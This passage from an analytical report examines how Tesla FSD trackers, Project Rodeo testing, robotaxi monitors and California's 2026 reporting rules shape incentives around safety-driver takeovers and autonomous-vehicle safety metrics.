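| Version 12.5.1 | Every disengagement, owners | 31 | Electrek |
| Version 12.5.1 | Critical disengagements, owners | 174 | Electrek |
| Similar software | Interventions, testing firm AMCI | 13 | Electrek |
| Version 13.2.9, July 2025 | Critical disengagements, owners | about 340 | Fortune |
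| Version 14, June 2026 | Critical disengagements, owners | about 1,950 | Roth |

The first three rows come from Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving third-party testing shows ridiculous 13 miles between interventions*. The owners' critical figure is more than 13 times AMCI's, and much of the gap comes from differences in what they counted.

The tracker also gives a rough check on Elluswamy's forecast. A thousandfold gain with version 13, after a hundredfold gain with version 12.5, implies a tenfold step between the two. Owners' miles per critical disengagement only about doubled, from 174 to 340. Musk nevertheless praised the tracker's results. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the improvement he was celebrating was only from 21 miles to 40 in city driving. Easier highway miles had supplied most of the rest of the gain. In July, the tracker's operator, named Martinez, told Fortune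 (2025) that Musk's remark about struggling to find disengagements was "such BS".

Owners can't be using "critical" the way Elluswamy does. Tesla's European dossier shows that people driving its newer cars by hand in North America in 2025 had one minor collision about every 650,000 miles, where "minor" means an impact at least hard enough for the car's airbag electronics to detect. If every critical disengagement had prevented a collision of that kind, version 14 on its own would crash more than 300 times as often as a person. More likely, most of these takeovers prevented something less serious, such as a traffic violation or a near miss. The tracker therefore can't show whether FSD has reached the human collision rate, though it may show whether FSD is improving.

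Even that is difficult, because the volunteers choose themselves. For *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, Roth extracted data from 387 testers in June 2026 to find out why miles per critical disengagement had jumped about twentyfold with version 14.1 and then fallen sharply. The peak of 9,300 city miles came from a handful of drives by people with early access, and with so few critical disengagements, one more can halve the figure. Roth concluded that the figure fell mostly because it was settling to its true level as more owners got the software, and that version 14 was still 5 to 8 times better than version 13.

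New testers don't seem to explain the drop, since excluding those with under 50 miles changed the share of clean drives by no more than half a percentage point. That test is fairly weak, because a tester with 60 miles still has little experience. Roth also compared 17 testers on both versions and found that 12 had improved or held steady. But the comparison included only testers who had recorded a critical disengagement on each version, so it left out anyone who had stopped having them. On version 14, 76% of testers' records contained no critical disengagement.

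A drive logged without a disengagement can mean that the software made no dangerous mistake or that the owner didn't notice one. Unlike paid drivers, owners have no manager asking for fewer takeovers, but many want the software to do well. The tracker has a ranking based on the percentage of drives without a disengagement, and it recognizes its top contributors every week. Fortune described the result as a friendly competition. Rewarding people for logging many miles seems harmless, but rewarding drives without disengagements gives them a reason not to take over when they are unsure.

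### Drives without an intervention

A drive with no interventions is better publicity than an average intervention rate. Tesla's dossier includes videos from Europe, North America and a test track in which FSD stays engaged throughout and the driver never intervenes. Owners also post their own intervention-free runs. *FSD V14.3.3 Now Tracks Your Intervention-Free Driving Stats*, a blog post by the accessories vendor Basenor, reports that cars have shown owners statistics on their intervention-free driving since that version. One prominent Tesla enthusiast used it to publicize 41.3 miles without an intervention over three days.

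A 41.3-mile run without a disengagement would have been unremarkable two years earlier. Owners recorded 31 miles per disengagement for version 12.5.1. If disengagements occurred independently at that constant rate, about 26% of runs that long would have had none. Longer runs are also less impressive when many people attempt them. If a hundred owners each drove 2,800 miles across the United States at version 14's rate of one critical disengagement per 1,950 miles, about 24 would arrive without one, and the public would hear mostly about those drives.

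A publicized run also gives the driver more reason not to take over. After 2,700 miles without a takeover, a single precautionary one spoils the whole attempt, so the temptation to wait is greatest late in the run, when the driver is probably most tired. One takeover matters much less in an average over many drives. Tesla's selected clips show what FSD can do, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many clips Tesla left out.

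### Project Rodeo

In October 2024, Business Insider published an investigation of Project Rodeo, a Tesla program whose paid drivers tested FSD on public roads. It drew on interviews with about a dozen current and former drivers and engineers. According to The Drive's account, drivers let the cars run red lights, cross double yellow lines, ignore stop signs and exceed speed limits. When drivers took over because a situation had become uncomfortable, supervisors would tell them they had done so too soon.

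One team specialized in critical interventions, but drivers in other roles also felt pressure to let risky situations continue, and sometimes to create them, in order to keep their jobs. John Bernal, a former test driver and data analyst, said that nobody had told him outright to break the law but that it was strongly implied. He was trained to hold off braking "until the wheels touched the white line".

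If Bernal meant the stop line at an intersection, that left very little margin. A car that reaches the line at 30 mph travels another 36 feet before its driver reacts, assuming the 0.83-second average reaction time in California's first reports. A driver with a foot over the brake would react faster, but the car would still stop well past the line, where people cross.

The American drivers' accounts are stronger evidence of pressure than anything from Uber, because they describe supervisors criticizing particular takeovers and drivers who believed their jobs depended on waiting. Like the interviews in China, though, they don't show how common the pressure was. Tesla's European dossier describes its testing differently, with certified drivers on board to disengage when necessary. But the dossier covers a later program on another continent, so it neither confirms nor refutes what the American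 drivers said.

### Waiting for data and waiting for a figure

Engineers told Business Insider that they wanted drivers to wait before taking over because they got more data the longer the car drove itself. One of the Chinese companies gave its drivers a similar reason. Nothing in the Rodeo accounts connects the supervisors' complaints with Tesla's miles between critical interventions.

Waiting to take over in order to collect data may even make that figure worse. If a car approaches a red light too fast, a cautious driver brakes early and records the takeover as discomfort. A Rodeo driver waits, and either the car stops by itself or the driver brakes at the last moment and records the takeover as critical. Waiting reduces the total number of takeovers, but those that remain are more serious. A driver trying to make the figure look good would also wait, but would then have a reason to give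 the late takeover a milder label.

The person on the crosswalk faces the same danger in both cases, but the company would need a different remedy for each. Dropping the published figure would not have helped Bernal, because his supervisors would still have wanted the recording. They needed another way to get it, such as simulation or a closed course, where Tesla already does some testing. If they ask a driver to wait on a public road, they can set the limit by speed and distance to other people, and let the driver take over earlier without having to explain why.

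In April 2025, a Tesla executive told investors that the company's test fleet in Austin could go many days without an intervention that was critical for robotaxi operation, which made it hard to know whether the software was getting better or worse, according to Rev's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*. This was another reason Tesla was building simulations, including video generated by neural networks. If the simulations work, engineers will have less need for drivers to wait before taking over.

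Better simulation doesn't change the incentives of an owner protecting a takeover-free streak or a manager protecting a target. The company has to remove the reward for avoiding takeovers by taking the takeover count out of drivers' evaluations and the streak off the owner's screen. It can still count takeovers for engineering purposes.

### Monitors in the robotaxis

When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, each car carried a safety monitor in the passenger seat. The monitor had no steering wheel or pedals, but could press a "Stop in Lane" button on the center touchscreen. In what Teslarati called the first true intervention, a monitor pressed it when a car seemed confused by a UPS truck parallel parking ahead. In an earlier incident, another car had seemed very confused but recovered without the monitor intervening.

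A button that stops the car is little use if the danger is coming from behind or the car needs to get out of an intersection. The monitors also worked in front of an audience. The passenger in the car behind the UPS truck was a Tesla investor with a YouTube channel, and the ride ended up on video. An audience could make a monitor reluctant to press the button, though no monitor has said so in these accounts. It also made the car's mistakes harder to hide.

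Monitors and other staff did intervene. OECD's *Tesla Robotaxi Test Rides Require Human Intervention After AI Driving Errors* (2025), an entry in an incident database, summarizes five rides that Business Insider took in July 2025. A human had to step in three times, once because the car was going the wrong way down a one-way street. Three months earlier, Tesla had told investors that critical interventions were so rare that its whole Austin fleet could go days without one. Tesla's definition of "critical" probably excluded much of what a passenger would find alarming, though Business Insider may just have been unlucky.

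Musk announced the removal of the monitors in Austin in January 2026, but the change took much longer. Observations by the independent website Robotaxi Tracker first suggested in August that the city's service had become fully driverless, according to IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026). Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) was similarly cautious. On September 3, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than a million miles unsupervised, up from 380,000 in late July, according to James's *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (2026).

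A million miles is too few to show how safe the service is. At the rates in Tesla's dossier, people manually driving its newer cars on city roads would have had about one major collision, or none, in that distance. The total also doesn't measure how much human help the cars needed, because it rises whether or not anyone intervenes.

Tesla still has remote operators who can take over its cars. eWeek's *Not So Autonomous* reports that Tesla described their role in a March 26 letter to Senator Edward Markey, who had questioned seven companies. Tesla wrote that the operators may briefly take direct control of a car in rare cases, after every other kind of intervention has failed. The company doesn't allow this at highway speeds. Making direct control a last resort is reasonable for someone driving over a data connection, but it also means operators have to wait before taking over.

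The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration collects reports of crashes involving FSD and the robotaxis, so its data don't include takeovers that prevented a crash. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critic's analysis published in late November, finds that crashes in both groups had risen faster than miles driven, and that remote operators had intervened five times. Harder roads may explain part of the rise for FSD, since Motorhead also notes that city driving grew from 36% to 42% of FSD miles in under a year.

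## California's replacement of disengagement reporting in 2026

California stopped requiring disengagement reports in April 2026. A year earlier, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had planned to collect more disengagement data, but it dropped the reports after companies objected. Companies now report software failures, hard braking, stuck driverless cars, miles and crashes. Precautionary takeovers no longer count against a company. This gives companies much less reason to discourage them, though companies still decide which takeovers were precautionary.

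### From more reports to none

On April 25, 2025, the DMV published draft rules that would have made disengagement reports monthly instead of annual and added reports on hard braking and on driverless cars stuck in traffic. The department received 80 written comments and heard from 30 people at a hearing in San Francisco on June 10.

The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* summarizes many of these comments and the department's replies. Aurora complained that the draft defined disengagements too broadly. It said this would lead companies to report inconsistently and the public to misread the results. Daimler Truck wanted the DMV to rely on crash reports, police notices and each company's written safety case. Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, called the volume of reports costly and unnecessary and said that disengagements were not reliable indicators of safety. Stack, another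 truck developer, asked the DMV to eliminate the reports.

The department agreed and published a revision without them on December 3. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* describes the industry as "collectively opposed to expanding disengagement reporting". Companies had argued that the measure became less meaningful as they gained experience, and that they now relied on comparisons with human drivers. After a second revision in January, the DMV announced on April 28, 2026 that it had adopted the rules.

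One of the department's arguments in December was weak. The department accepted the industry's view that disengagements, software failures and stuck cars "all capture essentially the same scenario", which it described as a car coming to a safe stop. That fits a stuck driverless car, but a safety driver who takes the wheel usually keeps driving. In its final statement, the department says only that the software stops driving in all three cases, and adds that disengagements also happen for voluntary or routine reasons.

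That addition was the department's main reason for the change. It wanted data that reflected "actual performance issues rather than operational decisions or conservative safety practices". It also wanted to reduce paperwork. When a member of the public complained that the rules were too burdensome, the DMV listed the end of disengagement reports among the changes that reduced the burden.

The final statement describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, which is broader than the rule's text. Two months earlier, California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) had described disengagements as takeovers "due to a technology failure or other concern". The final statement's description may be closer to the April 2025 draft, which Aurora found too broad, than to the rule companies had been following.

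Companies could already leave out routine takeovers under the old rules, which affects how much the change could achieve. The more serious problem was therefore that each company decided for itself which takeovers counted as routine.

### Drivers in the debate

When the DMV explains why it ended the reports, it does not mention the critics' charge that the reports rewarded companies whose drivers held back from taking over. The charge is also absent from its summaries of the comments from Aurora, Daimler Truck, Kodiak and Plus, another truck developer. Those companies objected to the cost of the reports, their loose definitions and the weak connection between disengagements and safety.

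The DMV came closest in its remark about conservative safety practices, where it conceded that careful drivers could make a company's record look worse but treated this as a flaw in the data. Koopman and Templeton had argued that it also gave companies a reason to make their drivers less careful. The DMV did see a similar danger in its draft rule on hard braking, which it narrowed because counting "benign safety maneuvers" could make a car that had responded well look unsafe.

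The San Francisco County Transportation Authority wanted the state to keep collecting disengagement figures. Its *San Francisco County Transportation Authority Feedback on Proposed Regulations* (2025) lists disengagement rates among five measures the state should track, along with rates of collisions, injuries, deaths and stuck cars. The authority wanted the DMV to set a public standard for each and act whenever a company exceeded one. It had made a similar request in 2024, and both requests are open to the same objection, that a limit on disengagements would discourage precautionary takeovers.

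The authority's other requests carried less of that risk. It pointed out that calculating a rate requires miles as well as events, and that the draft did not require companies to report miles driven in commercial service. It also calculated that 100 cars each driving 25 miles a day would take 20 days to cover the 50,000 miles required for the next stage of testing, and asked for at least a million miles instead. The DMV kept the 50,000-mile threshold but added reports of commercial miles.

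The department also rejected a proposal for either a "strike system" based on recorded close calls or a public hearing after more than three accidents. It replied that a fixed number of events was too rigid and that it could already restrict or suspend a company whose cars were unsafe. The lack of a cutoff also helps safety drivers, because no single takeover can push their company over a published limit.

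### What companies report now

The nearest replacement for a disengagement is a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the new testing rules, defines this as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its share of the driving on a sustained basis. The definition includes driving that is "degraded or inhibited". Companies testing with a safety driver must report each time the driver takes over in response to such a failure.

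| Measure | Cars covered | When companies report |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | Tests with a safety driver; commercial Level 3 cars | Monthly for tests, quarterly for commercial cars |
| Immobilizations (stuck cars) | Driverless tests; commercial Level 4 and 5 cars | Monthly for tests, quarterly for commercial cars |
| Hard braking | All tests | Monthly |
| Miles | Tests and commercial cars | Monthly for tests, quarterly for commercial cars |
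| Crashes | Tests and commercial cars | By the federal deadlines |
| Police notices of traffic violations | Tests and commercial cars | Within 72 hours of receiving the notice, or 24 if the officer marks it urgent |

Companies send the DMV the same reports on California crashes that they file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. If the federal government withdraws its reporting order, California will keep applying the June 2025 version.

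Police have been able to issue notices since July 1, 2026. Reporting on system failures, stuck cars, hard braking and test miles began 120 days after the rules took effect. If they took effect on the day the DMV announced their adoption, reporting began on August 26 and the first monthly reports on system failures were due in mid-September. Companies send these reports to the DMV, and the sections that require them set no date for publishing the data. Even if the public could see every filing, a few months of data would be too little to show a trend. The last disengagement reports end on November 30, 2025, so neither system seems to cover nearly nine months of testing.

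The new failure reports improve on the old ones in some ways. Companies must choose causes from a standard list, which includes software, hardware, weather, construction and the actions of other road users, and they still have to add a description in plain language. They must also give the location's latitude and longitude to four decimal places, which is precise to about 11 meters. But the form has no entry for how quickly the driver reacted or whether the driver was watching the road.

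### Who decides what was a failure

If $f$ is the number of system failures per mile, and $n$, $a$ and $r$ are again the shares noticed, acted on and reported, then

$$\text{miles per reported failure} = \frac{1}{f \times n \times a \times r}$$

Here $f$ replaces $s$, the number of doubtful situations per mile, in the equation for disengagements. The equation no longer includes a driver's readiness to act in a doubtful situation that involves no failure.

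The three invented drivers from earlier show the effect. Each drove 10,000 miles and faced 80 mild situations and 20 risky ones. Suppose that all of the risky situations and none of the mild ones were system failures, and that the company classifies every takeover honestly.

| Driver | Miles per disengagement | Failures reported, on average | Miles per reported failure | Crashes, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
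| A, always takes over | 100 | 20 | 500 | 0 |
| B, holds back | 556 | 18 | 556 | 0.18 |
| C, seldom looks | 556 | 3.6 | about 2,800 | 0.89 |

Under the new measure, B's company looks only 11% better than A's, so a company gains almost nothing by telling drivers to ignore mild situations. It may even gain when they act early, because braking before the car has clearly gone wrong is arguably a precautionary takeover. If the driver waits until the car crosses the line, there is a clear failure to report.

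Driver C, the most dangerous, looks the best. The *Order to Adopt* also states that companies must report "all" system failures, which could include those that no driver noticed. But the DMV explains in its final statement that companies must report a failure only if the driver takes over in response to it, so a distracted driver still improves a company's record until there is a crash.

The company's judgment can change the figure just as much. If A's company classified half of its 20 failures as precautions, its miles per reported failure would double to 1,000, even if its cars drove no differently. The word "malfunction" is vague enough to allow this. When the Munich test van mistook a red light for a green one, it may not have had a broken part. A company that read "malfunction" as narrowly as Cruise apparently read "failure" in its 2017 report could report no system failures. The DMV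 probably expects a broader reading, since its definition includes degraded driving and its list of causes includes software issues.

It is also unclear whether takeovers at the limits of a car's abilities must be reported. If a car designed for dry roads meets heavy rain, the driver may have to take over even though nothing has malfunctioned. The rules list this as a separate reason for a driver to step in, but the reporting requirement refers only to failures.

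The DMV requires companies to report a failure "irrespective of the results of simulations", so they can no longer leave one out, as Waymo did, because a replay suggests it would have been harmless. They might still use a replay to argue that no failure occurred.

To check a company's choices, the DMV would have to look at the takeovers that the company did not report. It can demand sensor data and camera footage from the 30 seconds before a reported failure, and it has a general power to ask about incidents, but it can't ask about an unreported takeover without knowing that it happened. Beijing collects recordings from around every disengagement, so its inspectors can check the harmless ones too. California could get much of the same benefit by having companies log every takeover privately and then inspecting a random sample. It could keep the total unpublished to avoid reviving the old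 ranking.

The classification also affects permits. A company that wants to expand its driverless testing, for example to new conditions, must list its system failures from the previous year in its application. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, points out that the rules do not define the "unreasonable risk" for which a company can lose its permit. Companies therefore don't know how many failures would be too many, and may prefer to report as few as they can justify.

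The change doesn't prevent a company from setting its own target for takeovers. Uber chose its 13-mile goal in a state that didn't require reports, and Starsky's managers wanted to impress investors. Each company must give the DMV an outline of its training program. The outline shows some of what the company tells its drivers, but not what a supervisor says after a shift.

### Rewarding software that brakes too little

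A braking event counts if the software slows the car by at least 3 meters per second (6.7 mph), decelerating at more than 5 meters per second squared (0.51 g) for at least half a second. The road must also have a speed limit of 35 mph or higher. The DMV chose faster roads because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision there.

The count does not separate necessary braking from false alarms. Suppose a car is traveling at 45 mph when a person steps out 100 feet ahead. At 0.92 g, the full-braking rate police measured at the site of the Tempe crash, the car stops in about 74 feet. If the software brakes at 4.9 meters per second squared, just below the threshold for being counted, the car hits the person at about 23 mph. Neither figure includes the time the brakes take to build up force.

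No sensible company would choose a crash over a hard stop to avoid reporting the stop, and it would have to report the crash anyway. The danger is in doubtful cases, when the software has detected something but can't reliably identify it. Engineers can reduce the number of hard stops by making the software wait for more certainty before braking, but it will occasionally brake too late. Uber suppressed hard braking for one second because of false alarms, even though no state was counting hard stops. The new reports give companies another reason to delay braking, though probably a weak one compared with the consequences of a serious crash.

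The details in each report could weaken it further. Companies must give the type of object that triggered the braking, its distance and how fast the car was closing on it. Braking for "no recognized object" points to a false alarm, while braking for a pedestrian 60 feet away looks like good driving. However, companies report what the software perceived, so braking for an imagined pedestrian looks the same as braking for a real one. The draft would also have required companies to explain every event and what they had done about it. The DMV removed this requirement after companies complained about having to review each case by hand.

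A safety driver can also hide software that brakes too little. When the car fails to slow for a hazard and the driver brakes instead, the software has not produced a braking event. The company should report a system failure, but if it calls the takeover precautionary, neither the braking count nor the failure count changes. The braking figures are therefore hard to interpret without a reliable record of takeovers.

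Counting stuck driverless cars can discourage cautious stops, much as counting disengagements can discourage safety drivers from taking over. San Francisco had good reason to ask for these reports, which state how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether it was on rail tracks. But stopping may be the right response when the software is uncertain. A company can lower the count by making its software less likely to stop, or by pressing its remote staff to get cars moving quickly. In Cruise's 2023 crash, a car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over, which shows that moving a car out of the way can be more dangerous than leaving it stopped.

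Police notices are much harder for a company to influence, because an officer decides whether a violation occurred. A company can now receive a notice if its safety driver lets a car run a red light, which gives it a reason to want the driver to brake. But officers see only a tiny share of test driving, and would still miss violations on an empty road late at night.

### Waymo's freeway restriction

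Starting November 11, 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's cars from California's freeways because of events that its new counts could easily have missed. Paoletto reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. On Highway 280 in San Francisco, a driver filmed a Waymo trying to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. The DMV said that earlier corrective actions and restrictions had not stopped Waymo's cars from entering construction zones.

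Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions at the Highway 101 site. The rules allow the DMV to act without either. They define an imminent hazard as a condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the department waits for a full investigation.

If a commercial robotaxi drives into a closed lane and out again without crashing or getting stuck, only the miles appear in its company's regular reports, unless a police officer issues a notice. Even if companies had to count such incidents, a few would barely change the average for a fleet as large as Waymo's. The department acted because of what the cars had done and because they kept doing it, without waiting for a rate to cross a limit. A company can't avoid that kind of enforcement by asking its drivers to take over less often.

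This was Waymo's second halt to freeway rides in the state that year, and the company paused them in its other markets too (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026). It applies to Waymo's permits for commercial service and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026), so the company can apparently still test on freeways with a safety driver at the wheel. If one of those drivers steers away from a construction closure before the car reaches it, Waymo will have to decide whether that was a system failure or a precaution.
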